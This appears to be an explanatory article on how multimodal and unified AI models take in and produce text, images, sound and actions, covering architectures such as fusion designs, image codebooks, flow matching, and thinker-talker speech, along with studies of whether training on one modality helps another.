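# Multimodal and unified AI models, and whether merging separate systems speeds up AI progress

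## What did separate AI systems look like, and what does merging them mean?

A multimodal AI model takes in more than one kind of data, such as text and photographs. Each kind of data is called a *modality*, and the usual ones are text, images, sound, video and robot movements. A unified model is a single trained network that both takes in and produces more than one modality. GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, was probably the first unified model that many people used. A person can type to it, speak to it or show it a picture, and the same network produces the answer as text, speech or an image.

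Around 2015, engineers built a specialised system for each modality, and often for each task within a modality. When a product needed several systems, they fed the output of one model into the next. Many of these systems have since merged. Some researchers expect merging to make AI advance faster, and their reasons are good enough to deserve a test. Testing this requires knowing what was separate and what people mean by "merged".

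### Vision, speech, translation and games before 2017

Nearly all these systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives in many combinations and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces another list, such as a probability for each of a thousand possible labels. The multipliers are the network's parameters, and they start out random. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have reduced the error, and adjusts them all accordingly. It repeats this millions of times with further examples.

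*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) dates the revival of this technique to around 2010. Before then, specialists in each field wrote the code that turned raw pixels or sentences into input a learning program could use. Afterwards, programs learned to do this conversion during training as well, and results improved sharply.

Researchers in different fields shared a general recipe but used it to build different systems. Vision researchers used convolutional networks, which slide the same small pattern-detector across the whole image. Translation researchers used recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and keep a running summary. Each field also had its own data, such as labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, recordings of people reading newspaper text aloud, or pairs of translated sentences. In *One Model To Learn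 Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) objected that engineers had to design and tune a network for one problem and then repeat the effort for the next.

Game-playing systems were even more separate. They learned by trial and error from the game's score, a method called reinforcement learning. Researchers often used one design for many Atari video games but usually trained a new set of parameters for each game (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022, *A Generalist Agent*), so a network that had mastered Pong could not play Breakout.

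Researchers were about as divided as their software. Programs that write captions for photographs attracted new interest in the mid-2010s. The *Report of 2017 NSF Workshop on Multimedia Challenges, Opportunities and Research Roadmaps* (2019) attributes this interest to the combined efforts of the computer vision and language processing communities, which suggests that the two normally worked separately.

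### The transformer and pretraining

In June 2017 a group at Google published a network design called the transformer. It processes a sequence of tokens, which are units of input such as pieces of words, patches of an image or slices of sound. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer updates every vector with a weighted mixture of the others, using weights calculated from the vectors themselves. This operation, called attention, does not require the tokens to be words. During training, a transformer also processes all the tokens in a sequence at once, whereas a recurrent network must process them in order. This makes transformers well suited to the parallel chips used to train large networks.

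The other ingredient was pretraining. Human labels are expensive, so researchers train a network on a task that needs none, such as predicting the next word in a text or a missing word, then adapt it to the job they care about with a much smaller set of examples. Bommasani and colleagues date the shift to about 2019, when building on a pretrained language model became the normal way to do language research. They coined the term *foundation model* for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, could do many tasks passably given only a written description of them.

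Bommasani and colleagues also pointed out that if a whole field builds on a few base models, an improvement in one of them can benefit the whole field immediately, but a defect can also spread through it.

### Three things that people call merging

People use "merging" to mean a shared method, a shared network or a shared product, and they often cite evidence about one of these in arguments about another.

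A shared method means that separate models follow the same design. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues listed transformer-like models for text, images, speech, tables of data, protein sequences, organic molecules and reinforcement learning. Each model had its own parameters. If text researchers find a better way to train a transformer, protein researchers can copy it, but their model doesn't gain what the text model has learned.

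A shared network uses one set of trained parameters for several modalities. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety document for the model, says that the company trained GPT-4o on text, vision and audio together, and that one neural network processes all inputs and outputs. Training such a network on sound changes the same parameters that process text. This may improve its handling of text, which is called transfer, or worsen it if sound uses capacity that text needed, which is called capacity competition. Neither can happen between separate models. In practice, systems differ in how much they share. *OmniVChat* (2026) describes Qwen3-Omni, a Chinese model, as having one part that generates text and another that produces the tokens for speech, and Ming-Omni as sending the tokens of each modality to different sub-networks inside one model.

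A shared product is one service that passes requests to several models behind the scenes. ChatGPT's voice mode has worked this way since July 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a voice model that takes in sound and produces speech at the same time. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, the voice model hands it to GPT-5.5, a text model, and brings the answer back into the conversation. The user talks to a single assistant, but the two models remain separate. Two of the engineers, Uberti and Malkani, call this separating talking from thinking in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026). Developers who use OpenAI's programming interface can choose which model does the reasoning, whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or a competitor's model, according to *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (OpenAI, 2026). The weak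 point is the handoff between the models, and Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio* reports that some developers found the voice model sometimes confirmed a request aloud but never passed it on.

The categories can also overlap in one service. GPT-Live's voice model, for example, is itself a shared network for incoming and outgoing sound.

### Two early generalists

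The MultiModel, built by Kaiser and colleagues, was an early attempt at a shared network. It learned eight tasks at once: classifying photographs, captioning them, transcribing speech, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, and translating English to and from German and French. Small sub-networks converted text, images and sound into a common form, and a large shared body did most of the computation. All seven authors also co-wrote the transformer paper, which appeared the same month, and the MultiModel combined a similar attention mechanism with convolutions borrowed from vision.

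MultiModel performed clearly worse than the best specialised systems. On ImageNet, its five best guesses included the right label 86% of the time, compared with 95% for the record holder. In English-to-French translation, it scored 30.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 40.5 for the best system. Kaiser and colleagues had done little tuning and expected the gap to shrink with more.

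A more informative comparison was between the joint model and copies of the same design, each trained on one task. On photographs, the joint model was right 66% of the time and the single-task copy 67%. On English-to-German translation, the joint model was a point ahead. On speech, where there was much less data, the joint model was 41% accurate and the single-task copy 23%. Adding only ImageNet to the grammar task raised the share of fully correct sentence analyses from 11.7% to 12.7%, which is surprising because ImageNet contains no sentences. Some of the joint model's advantage may have come from having more parameters. The design was a mixture of experts, a network with many sub-networks of which only a few (here four) work on any one input. The joint model had 240 of these sub-networks, while the single-task copies had 60.

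Five years later DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, tried a transformer called Gato. It had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captions, conversation, the control of simulated bodies, and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. For the control tasks, it learned by imitating specialised agents that had already mastered them through reinforcement learning. Reed and colleagues recorded these agents at work and trained Gato to predict the next action, much as a language model predicts the next word.

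Gato handled an impressive range of tasks, but its performance was mediocre. It scored at least 50 on over 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the specialist scores 100. It equalled or beat the average human in 23 Atari games. Reed and colleagues then trained a network of the same design and size on the 51 Atari games alone, and it beat the average human in 44. They took the difference as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. They had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time. Competition between tasks for the network's limited capacity is a natural explanation, but Gato also spent less than a tenth of its training on those 51 games, and too little training on them would produce the same result.

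Gato did better as a starting point for learning new tasks, but the benefit varied by task. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, it succeeded in 60% of attempts on the real robot, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. But Gato had already trained on many recordings of red blocks being stacked on blue ones. On a boxing game that Reed and colleagues held back from training, a smaller version of Gato gained nothing from its broad training, and a network that started with random parameters seemed to learn the game better.

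By 2025 the claims had become bolder. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) states that the model matches or surpasses same-sized text-only and vision models from the same family. The model's developers believed this was the first evidence that joint training need not reduce performance in individual modalities.

### From pipeline to single network: the voice assistant

ChatGPT's first voice mode used three models in sequence. A speech recogniser turned the user's question into text, a language model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) wrote a reply, and a speech synthesiser turned the reply into sound. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives the average delay as 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

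The transcript lost information too. "I'm fine" is transcribed the same way whether the speaker is cheerful or close to tears. GPT-4 received the words without the tone, and could not directly observe multiple speakers or background noise. A more capable language model could not have recovered this information, because it was lost before the text reached the model. Converting the reply from text to speech had a similar limitation, so the system could not laugh, sing or express emotion.

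GPT-4o took in and produced sound directly. OpenAI says it responded in as little as 232 milliseconds and in 320 on average, about as long as a person takes to reply. It matched GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading text model at the time, on English text and code, so merging the systems did not visibly weaken performance in those areas.

It is harder to tell how much of the speed came from merging. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the old pipeline added 2.6 seconds, with the recogniser and synthesiser apparently unchanged, so a good part of the delay came from the language model rather than the connections between systems. GPT-4o was also a faster model, twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo by OpenAI's account. Such figures also depend on where the delay is measured from. The Qwen3-Omni report gives 234 milliseconds to the first packet of sound, while *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) gives about one second for a later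 model, measured from the customer's end of the connection. The loss of tone of voice is clearer evidence for a shared network, because the pipeline itself caused it.

According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*, OpenAI launched the new version as Advanced Voice Mode in the summer of 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-Live, which still handles sound in one network but passes harder thinking back to a separate one.

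### A higher level or a faster rate

The software developer and writer Willison (2026) notes that until July 2026 the app's voice mode still ran on a model of the GPT-4o era, whose knowledge stopped some time in 2024. He had mostly given up using it. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives acknowledged that the lack of access to the newest text models had been a limitation. The old three-model pipeline could use a newer text model, and OpenAI ran it with GPT-5.5 Instant in the middle for a demonstration that same month. Merging had made the voice assistant much better in one step, but the assistant then did not improve for two years while the text models did.

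This is only one product, and the standstill was probably partly a commercial choice. OpenAI had given outside developers a newer voice model, GPT-Realtime-2, in May 2026, according to *One model talks, another one thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Still, the case separates two claims that are easily confused.

Suppose a measure of capability rises by five points a year. If merging adds ten points once and the yearly gain stays at five, AI moves two years ahead of where it would otherwise have been and stays two years ahead. If merging instead raises the yearly gain from five points to six, the effect is small at first, equals the ten-point jump after ten years, and exceeds it after that. If capability is written as C(t) = a + bt, where t is time in years, the single jump raises a, the level, while the larger yearly gain raises b, the rate. A merged system could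 also start out worse than the specialists but improve faster, which would lower a and raise b. The two effects are hard to tell apart in data. If one field after another switches to a shared network and each gets a single jump, the total looks like a faster rate until no fields are left to switch.

The early papers' arguments for merging were about the speed of progress, but their experiments compared scores at a single moment. Kaiser and colleagues wanted to spare engineers the repeated work of designing a network for every problem. Reed and colleagues expected general models to eventually overtake specialised ones because they make better use of growing computing power. In most of the experiments, the specialised models were ahead. The results left open whether merging gives a one-time gain or makes later progress faster.

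## How does one network take in and produce text, images, sound and actions?

Two modalities can affect each other inside a network only where they pass through the same parameters. How much they share depends on how engineers convert images, sounds and movements into vectors that a transformer can process, and on how they convert its output back. A transformer does the same arithmetic on a vector whether it came from a word or an image patch, so most of the design work is at the input and the output.

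### From raw data to tokens

Text is the easiest of these to handle. A tokeniser, a program with a fixed list of word pieces, splits the text into those pieces and replaces each one with its number in the list. The network then looks up each number's vector in a table, and training adjusts these vectors along with the network's other parameters. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team expanded their list from 150,000 to 250,000 entries, which made encoding and decoding 10–60% more efficient in most languages.

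Engineers cut images into squares because images do not come in ready-made pieces. For *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a series of unified models from scratch at Meta and New York University. They resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels and, in one version, cut it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives a grid of 16 by 16 patches, or 256 tokens. Each patch has 196 pixels with three colour values each, so it starts as a list of 588 numbers. One matrix multiplication turns this list into a vector of the same length as the transformer's word vectors.

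The patches are then placed in a single sequence, row by row. This obscures the layout, because patch 17 lies directly below patch 1 but comes sixteen places after it. Models therefore attach position information to each vector. In *SenseNova-U1* (2026), a unified model from the Chinese company SenseTime, every token has coordinates for its place in the sequence, its row and its column, with the row and column set to zero for words.

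An image of H by W pixels with patches p pixels wide gives HW/p² tokens, so doubling the image's height and width quadruples the number of tokens. Larger patches shorten the sequence, but each vector must then represent more numbers. SenseNova-U1 uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which would cut the same 224-pixel image into only 49 tokens, with 3,072 numbers per patch. Tong and colleagues sampled video at one frame per second, and at 256 tokens a frame, a minute of video comes to 15,360 tokens.

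Sound needs more preparation. Qwen3.5-Omni starts with 16,000 readings of the sound wave per second. Every 10 milliseconds, a program measures the energy in a 25-millisecond window across 128 frequency bands, so each second of sound becomes 100 steps of 128 numbers. Convolutional layers then reduce the number of steps by a factor of 16, leaving 6.25 tokens per second, each covering about 160 milliseconds. At this rate, ten hours of sound come to 225,000 tokens, which fits within the model's limit of 256,000.

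A robot's movement can be described by a few numbers, such as how far to drive and how far to turn. The Navigation World Model, an earlier system, fed these numbers into the network as a special kind of vector. Tong and colleagues wrote them out as text, so the network needs no new parts. An ordinary text tokeniser would cut a command such as "forward 0.50, left 0.00, turn 0.12" (an invented example) into perhaps fifteen or twenty tokens. Because the commands are text, a person can also type an instruction such as "get out of the shadow!" where the model would normally receive numbers.

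### Late fusion and early fusion

In the patch example above, the transformer receives little more than raw colour values and must itself detect that some of the patches contain fur. Late fusion uses a separate network for this, an encoder that already turns images into informative vectors.

*Qwen3.8-Omni* describes a model of this type, with one encoder for images and two for sound. One sound encoder represents what the sound contains, and the other represents where it comes from and how its source moves. A small connecting layer after each encoder converts the encoder's vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The converted vectors join the word vectors in a single sequence, ordered by time, with timestamps inserted as ordinary text.

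The Qwen team built its model by joining parts that were already trained. They first froze the language model and trained only the connecting layers, then the encoders as well. The usual reason for this order is that an untrained connecting layer produces nonsense, and training the language model on nonsense would damage it. They then unfroze and trained the whole model on about 2.5 trillion tokens, of which 1.1 trillion were text. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the team trained the general sound encoder on 40 million hours of recordings with transcripts produced by Qwen3-ASR, a specialised speech recogniser.

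SenseNova-U1 is an example of early fusion. Two convolutional layers turn each image patch into a vector, and the same transformer then processes both patches and words. The two layers learn together with the rest of the network, and the model uses no pretrained image encoder. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, takes in raw image patches and raw sound in a similar way. Late fusion reuses networks that are already trained, while early fusion avoids deciding in advance which details of an image reach the transformer.

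"Early fusion" describes a model's architecture, and an early-fusion model can still be built from pretrained ones. SenseNova-U1 started from an earlier vision-language model, and the later layers of its 8-billion-parameter version came from a pretrained language model. The popular label "native" is even less informative because its meaning varies. The Qwen team uses it for a model with three separate encoders, whereas *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) uses it for the way visual information enters and leaves a model, regardless of how the model was previously trained.

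### Images as a sequence of codes

To produce text, a language model turns the last vector in the sequence into a probability for every entry in its list. A program picks an entry according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. During training, the correct next token is available, and the error, or loss, is

L_LM = −Σᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token in position i, and θ stands for all the network's parameters. p_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the network assigns to the correct token after processing those before it, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the passage. A correct token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6.

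The most direct way to make such a model produce images is to build a list of picture pieces. An image tokeniser is a network that turns each region of an image into a vector, then replaces that vector with the closest match in a codebook, a learned list of standard vectors. The match's position in the codebook becomes the token. A decoder, trained with the tokeniser, turns a grid of these tokens back into pixels. The language model then needs only a longer list of tokens, and the same loss works for both words and pictures.

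Chameleon, which Meta published in 2024, works this way. To keep training stable, its developers added normalisation steps to the standard transformer and lowered the learning rate. In *Emu3* (2024), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the tokeniser assigns one of 32,768 codes to each region of 8 by 8 pixels, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 codes, or 4,096 tokens. In training, the caption usually comes before the image, with the resolution written as text between them. Special markers show the start of the image, the end of each row and the end of the image. Some captions come after the image instead, so that next-token prediction also teaches the model to describe pictures. Because an image has far more tokens than its caption, the developers gave image tokens half the weight of text tokens in the loss.

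Each code comes from a list of 32,768 and so carries 15 bits, which means the image's 4,096 codes take up 7,680 bytes. The original pixels take up 786,432 bytes, about a hundred times as much. Photographs contain a lot of repetition, and the decoder can fill in plausible texture, but small print and distant faces may come out wrong.

One remedy is a bigger codebook. *Emu3.5* (2025) has 131,072 image codes alongside 151,854 text tokens. Its tokeniser needs only a quarter as many tokens for the same image, and an optional second decoder produces the image at twice the resolution. The tokeniser has 455 million parameters, so the system still includes a large image encoder outside the main model.

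Generating images one token at a time is also slow. A 512-pixel image still takes 1,024 tokens, so the model must run 1,024 times. The Emu3.5 team therefore added a short training phase that lets the network fill in all of an image's tokens in parallel, over several rounds, while still writing text one token at a time. They report that this cuts the time per image to about a twentieth.

*LongCat-Next* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, represents each image region with several codes. The first code gives an approximation, and each later code describes the error that remains. Two levels of 1,000 codes each give a million combinations, but the model has to learn only 2,000 codes. At the input, the network adds the vectors for all levels into one. At the output, a small separate transformer produces the codes one level at a time, so the large network runs only once for each region. The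 model handles sound in the same way, with 12.5 positions per second.

The Meituan team also state what a good set of codes must achieve. If I is an image, z its codes, Q a question about the image and A the answer, they want P(A | z, Q) ≈ P(A | I, Q). Someone with only the codes should be about as likely to give any particular answer as someone with the image. This standard is demanding because the questions can be about anything, including small print in the image.

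### Predicting words and removing noise

Rounding every image region to a codebook entry loses information. To avoid this, *Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) keeps image patches as continuous vectors. The network then has no list of possible image outputs to assign probabilities to, so it needs another way to produce images.

Zhou and colleagues used diffusion, the method behind most specialised image generators. A program adds random noise to training images, and their network learns to remove it by predicting the noise that was added. To draw a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Tong and colleagues kept the overall design but used flow matching, a closely related method with simpler formulas.

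Neither team normally works on raw pixels. Zhou and colleagues first compress the image with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks in which an encoder squeezes an image into fewer numbers and a decoder reconstructs it. Such an encoder can turn each square of 8 by 8 pixels into eight numbers, for example. Tong and colleagues tested VAEs too, but their standard model uses SigLIP 2, an encoder trained to capture what an image shows. Call the encoded image z₀ and let ε be random noise of the same size. Training mixes the two:

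z_t = (1 − t)ε + t z₀

The number t is random and lies between 0 and 1. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean image. As t increases, z_t moves from noise to image in a straight line, and its rate of change is z₀ − ε. The network has to predict this rate, or velocity, from the noisy mixture:

L_flow = E ‖v_θ(z_t, t, c) − (z₀ − ε)‖²

Here v_θ is the network's prediction and c is the context, such as a caption. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences, and E is the average over training images, noise and values of t.

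For example, suppose the data is a single number with a clean value of 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25. The network receives 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the correct velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Following that velocity for the remaining three quarters of the way gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the clean value.

At the start, the noise is compatible with every picture that fits the caption, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of all those pictures, which is a blur. Instead of jumping straight to that prediction, the model moves a short way towards it, predicts again from the new position and gradually settles on one picture. Tong and colleagues use 25 steps, after which a decoder turns the result into pixels.

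The complete training loss is a weighted sum:

L = λ_LM L_LM + λ_flow L_flow

The two weights, λ_LM and λ_flow, determine how strongly errors in text and errors in images change the parameters. Tong and colleagues set them to 1.0 and 3.0 to keep training stable. Because the two losses are in different units, these values don't mean that images matter three times as much as text. Each training step adjusts the shared parameters to reduce the weighted sum of the two losses.

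A Transfusion model switches between the two methods as it generates. It produces text one token at a time until it produces a start-of-image marker. The program then adds a block of pure noise to the sequence, and the network removes the noise over many steps, replacing the previous version of the block each time. When the image is finished, the program adds an end marker and text generation resumes.

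The two kinds of output also need different attention patterns. In training, a language model predicts every token of a passage at the same time. If the fifth token could attend to the sixth, the network could copy it without learning anything about language. Each text token can therefore attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which are also the only ones that exist when the model generates text.

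Image patches, unlike words, have no natural order, and a dog's tail has to match its head wherever the two appear. Zhou and colleagues therefore let all the patches of an image attend to each other. The network can't simply copy the answer, because the patches it receives are noisy and it has to predict the clean version. If a sequence contains a ten-token caption, an image of 256 patches and a further sentence, each patch attends to the caption and all 256 patches, but not to the sentence that follows. Tong and colleagues treat each video frame as one such block, which can also attend to earlier frames. Emu3 instead predicts its image codes in reading order, so it completes the top of an image before it starts on the bottom.

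Mixing the two patterns causes a problem when a description follows an image in training, because the words attend to an image that the program has just covered in noise. SenseNova-U1 avoids this by separating clean and noisy patches. Noisy patches can attend to clean inputs, but words and clean patches cannot attend to noisy ones.

According to *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy*, many unified models combine generating text in sequence with flow matching over patches that attend to each other.

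### One representation for describing and drawing

A VAE like the one in Transfusion is a weak point when the model has to answer questions about a picture. Its training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so it keeps edges and textures without sorting them into objects. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the output of the widely used VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The classifier named the right category for about 8% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 84.5% when it used vectors from DINOv2, an image encoder trained to capture content.

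Many researchers believed that encoders such as DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 kept the meaning of an image but discarded the detail needed to redraw it. Several unified models, including DeepSeek's Janus and ByteDance's BAGEL, therefore use two image encoders, one for understanding and one for generation. This works, but it adds parts and computation, and the model has different representations of the same picture for understanding and for generation.

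Zheng and colleagues tried to make one encoder serve both purposes. Their representation autoencoder freezes an existing encoder, such as DINOv2, and trains only a new decoder to turn the encoder's vectors back into pixels. The training penalises differences between the reconstruction and the original in pixel values and visual features, and uses another network that learns to tell the two apart. With DINOv2, the reconstructions were slightly better than the VAE's, scoring 0.49 against 0.62 on a measure of distance from real images.

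Part of the explanation may be the size of the encoder's output. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the encoder produces 256 vectors of 768 numbers, or 196,608 numbers in total, exactly as many as the image has colour values. The VAE reduces the same image to 4,096 numbers. With so many more numbers available, the encoder can represent the content in an orderly way without having to discard detail.

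However, a standard diffusion transformer did much worse on these large vectors than on VAE output. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested the simplest case they could find, learning to reproduce a single image. A network whose internal vectors had 384 numbers failed. Doubling its number of layers did not help, but widening the vectors to 768 did. The researchers proved that the average loss in this case cannot fall below (n − d)/n, because noise spreads in all n dimensions of a token and a network with only d numbers per token cannot carry all of it. For d = 384 and n = 768, this limit is 0.5, and the measured loss was 0.52.

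The researchers fixed this by making the network at least as wide as the encoder's vectors, with a wide but shallow final part to limit computation. They also used noisier training examples and added noise when training the decoder, so that it could handle slightly imperfect vectors. Tong and colleagues used this approach in their unified models, with SigLIP 2 as the only image encoder.

SenseNova-U1 uses neither kind of encoder. Its developers argue that any intermediate representation forces a compromise between meaning and detail, so their network predicts the clean pixels of each patch. Subtracting the noisy value from this prediction and dividing by the remaining time, 1 − t, gives the velocity. In the example above, this is (0.8 + 0.1) / 0.75 = 1.2, as before.

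### Speech and actions as output

LongCat-Next uses one network to produce both text and speech, while Qwen3.5-Omni uses two transformers, called the thinker and the talker. This two-transformer design dates from the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which compares the talker to a human mouth.

The thinker takes in text, images and sound and writes the reply as text. The talker receives this text as it appears, along with vectors from inside the thinker, and predicts speech tokens, each standing for a short slice of sound. As in LongCat-Next, a slice has several levels of codes. The talker supplies the first level, a small module adds the others, and a convolutional network converts them all into a sound wave. Since this happens slice by slice, the model can start speaking long before the thinker has finished its reply. The Qwen team calculate that the smaller Flash version starts speaking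 after 235 milliseconds with one user and 352 milliseconds with eight at once.

This resembles the pipeline behind ChatGPT's first voice mode. The important difference is that the talker receives vectors carrying information about the conversation that never appears in the text. It can use this information to adjust its loudness, rhythm and emotion, but the thinker alone still determines the wording.

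Keeping the voice in step with the text is difficult. A number such as 2,048 takes a few text tokens but a second or more to pronounce. Qwen3.5-Omni's predecessor paired text and sound tokens one to one. The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video* explains that differences in rate often led to dropped words and garbled numbers in live conversation. Qwen3.5-Omni puts text and speech tokens into one sequence and limits how far the speech can run ahead of the text. Suppose a sentence has 10 text tokens and 60 speech tokens, a ratio of six speech tokens to one text token. The sequence can't exceed that ratio at any point, so after three text tokens it can contain at most 18 speech tokens.

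For actions, the simplest method is again to predict the next token, as DeepMind's Gato did when it controlled a robot arm. Tong and colleagues instead used their model as a simulator that outputs only images. It predicts what a robot's camera would show after a given movement, and a separate search program chooses the movement. The program tries 120 sequences of actions over eight steps, compares the last predicted image of each with a picture of the goal, and adjusts the sequences to bring the two closer.

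### What the modalities share inside the network

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then transforms each token's vector separately. The feed-forward layers usually hold most of the parameters. A caption can influence a picture only if attention processes the tokens of both together, but designers can give each modality its own feed-forward layers without blocking that influence.

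In Emu3, words and image codes have their own entries in the table of vectors, and every layer after that processes both. Transfusion is almost as unified. It uses a single transformer, with small separate parts for each modality at the input and output.

Tong and colleagues' models normally use the same attention layers for text and images but separate feed-forward layers. Their standard model has 2.3 billion parameters, of which each token uses 1.5 billion. A fully shared model with the same computation per token would have 1.5 billion parameters in total, so separating the feed-forward layers takes more memory but hardly any more computation.

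With a fixed split, the designer must decide how much of the network each modality gets. In a mixture of experts, a small component called a router learns which sub-networks, or experts, should process each token. Tong and colleagues built one version with 13.5 billion parameters and 256 experts, 16 of which process any given token. They also tried reserving one expert for all text tokens and one for all image tokens, with the router choosing the other 15 from the remaining 254. In the version they examined after training, most experts handled mainly text without having been assigned to it, and experts for images or for both were more common in the later layers.

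SenseNova-U1 separates even the parameters that attention uses. All tokens still share one sequence and exchange information in every layer, but two complete sets of parameters process them. The understanding set processes words and finished images, and the generation set processes the noisy patches of an image in progress. In the smaller version, each set has 8.2 billion parameters. In the larger version, the understanding set has 128 experts and the generation set has 32, and each token uses eight experts from its own set.

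*Accelerating Unified Multimodal Models with Core-Expansion Routing and Unified Computation Scheduling* (2026) draws similar distinctions among earlier models: Chameleon and Emu3 couple understanding and generation tightly, BAGEL shares only part of the computation, and Janus keeps separate image encoders in front of a common network. These differences matter for any experiment on whether one modality helps another. In Emu3, learning to draw a cat changes the same layers that process the word "cat", whereas SenseNova-U1 uses separate parameters for the two tasks, so learning to draw can change the parameters that process the word only indirectly, through attention.

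## Does learning from text make a model better with images, and the reverse?

Most multimodal models start from a trained language model, which makes transfer hard to measure. If such a model answers questions about photographs well, it may have learned to do so from the photographs, or it may be relying on its earlier language training. Two studies from 2026 reduce this problem by starting from random parameters: *Beyond Language Modeling*, by Tong and colleagues, and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford. Their designs are almost the same, with shared attention but separate feed-forward layers for text and images. Both studies normally used SigLIP 2, an image encoder already trained on captioned images, but both also tried raw pixels.

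### What images do to text

Both studies measure skill with text by perplexity, which comes straight from the loss for predicting the next token. If L_LM is the total loss on a passage of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(L_LM / n)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/16 has a perplexity of 16, the same as picking at random from 16 equally likely tokens.

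Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of web text alone, and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. With the amount of text held constant, any loss of skill with text must come from the added data.

Adding video without accompanying text did no harm, and the model's perplexity on held-out web text was even slightly lower than the text-only model's. Adding captioned images from the web gave the worst perplexity of the mixtures. A mixture of video, captioned images and robot navigation clips was slightly worse than text alone. On a collection of notes that resembled the training text less, every mixture did worse relative to the text-only model than it had on the web text. Training on images may therefore make a model slightly worse at handling unfamiliar writing.

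Since silent video did no damage, Tong and colleagues suspected the captions. Captions are text too, and learning to predict one such as "brown leather handbag, gold clasp" (an invented example) trains a model on a kind of writing that is rare in articles and forum posts. They represented captions and web text as vectors and measured the distance between them. It was 0.196 for ordinary web captions, 0.215 for captions from the stock-photo company Shutterstock and 0.286 for captions rewritten by a machine. The two more distant kinds also worsened perplexity more, especially on the notes.

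A correlation across only three kinds of caption is weak evidence, but *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* supports the same explanation with a different experiment. Language scores fell slightly when the researchers added image descriptions to a fixed 50 billion tokens of text, but only fluctuated when they added images for the model to generate.

Machine-written captions can be the worst for a model's text performance but the best for its vision. They improved answers to questions about images, presumably because they describe more of what is there. A developer who wants a model that is good with images may have to accept slightly worse prose, or find captions that read more like ordinary writing.

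### What text does for images

Learning from text has a larger and more consistent effect on a model's work with images than the reverse. Tong and colleagues trained models on combinations of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion tokens of text and of multimodal data. For any fixed amount of visual data, adding text improved the images the model generated. They suggest this is because the tests require images that match a written prompt, and a model that understands text better will follow prompts better.

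That can't be the whole explanation, because text also helps when there is no prompt. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* fixed the visual data at 50 billion tokens and varied the text from 0 to 200 billion tokens. With more text, the loss for generating images fell, both with and without captions. Answers to questions about images also improved, most of all when the question needed outside knowledge or the image contained writing or charts.

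The model with the most text trained on five times as many tokens as the model with none, so its shared layers had far more training overall. An experiment by Tong and colleagues removes this difference by giving every model 100 billion tokens. One model trained only on questions and answers about images, while the others got 20 billion tokens of these and 80 billion of either video, captioned images or plain text. All the models then trained once through the same collection of visual exercises before the test. Every mixed model beat the one that had trained on visual questions alone, although each had seen only a fifth as many of them.

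Training on 80 billion tokens of text without images improved the model's answers to visual questions more than training on another 80 billion tokens of visual questions. Part of the reason may be that questions about images resemble each other, so later tokens add little that the first 20 billion did not contain. Even so, the result is some evidence against training a specialist model only on its specialty.

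*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also splits work with images into understanding, where the model sees an image and produces text, and generation, where it reads text and produces an image. Training on understanding clearly improved generation, but training on generation had no consistent effect on understanding or on text. The pattern was the same with raw pixels and with two other image input formats.

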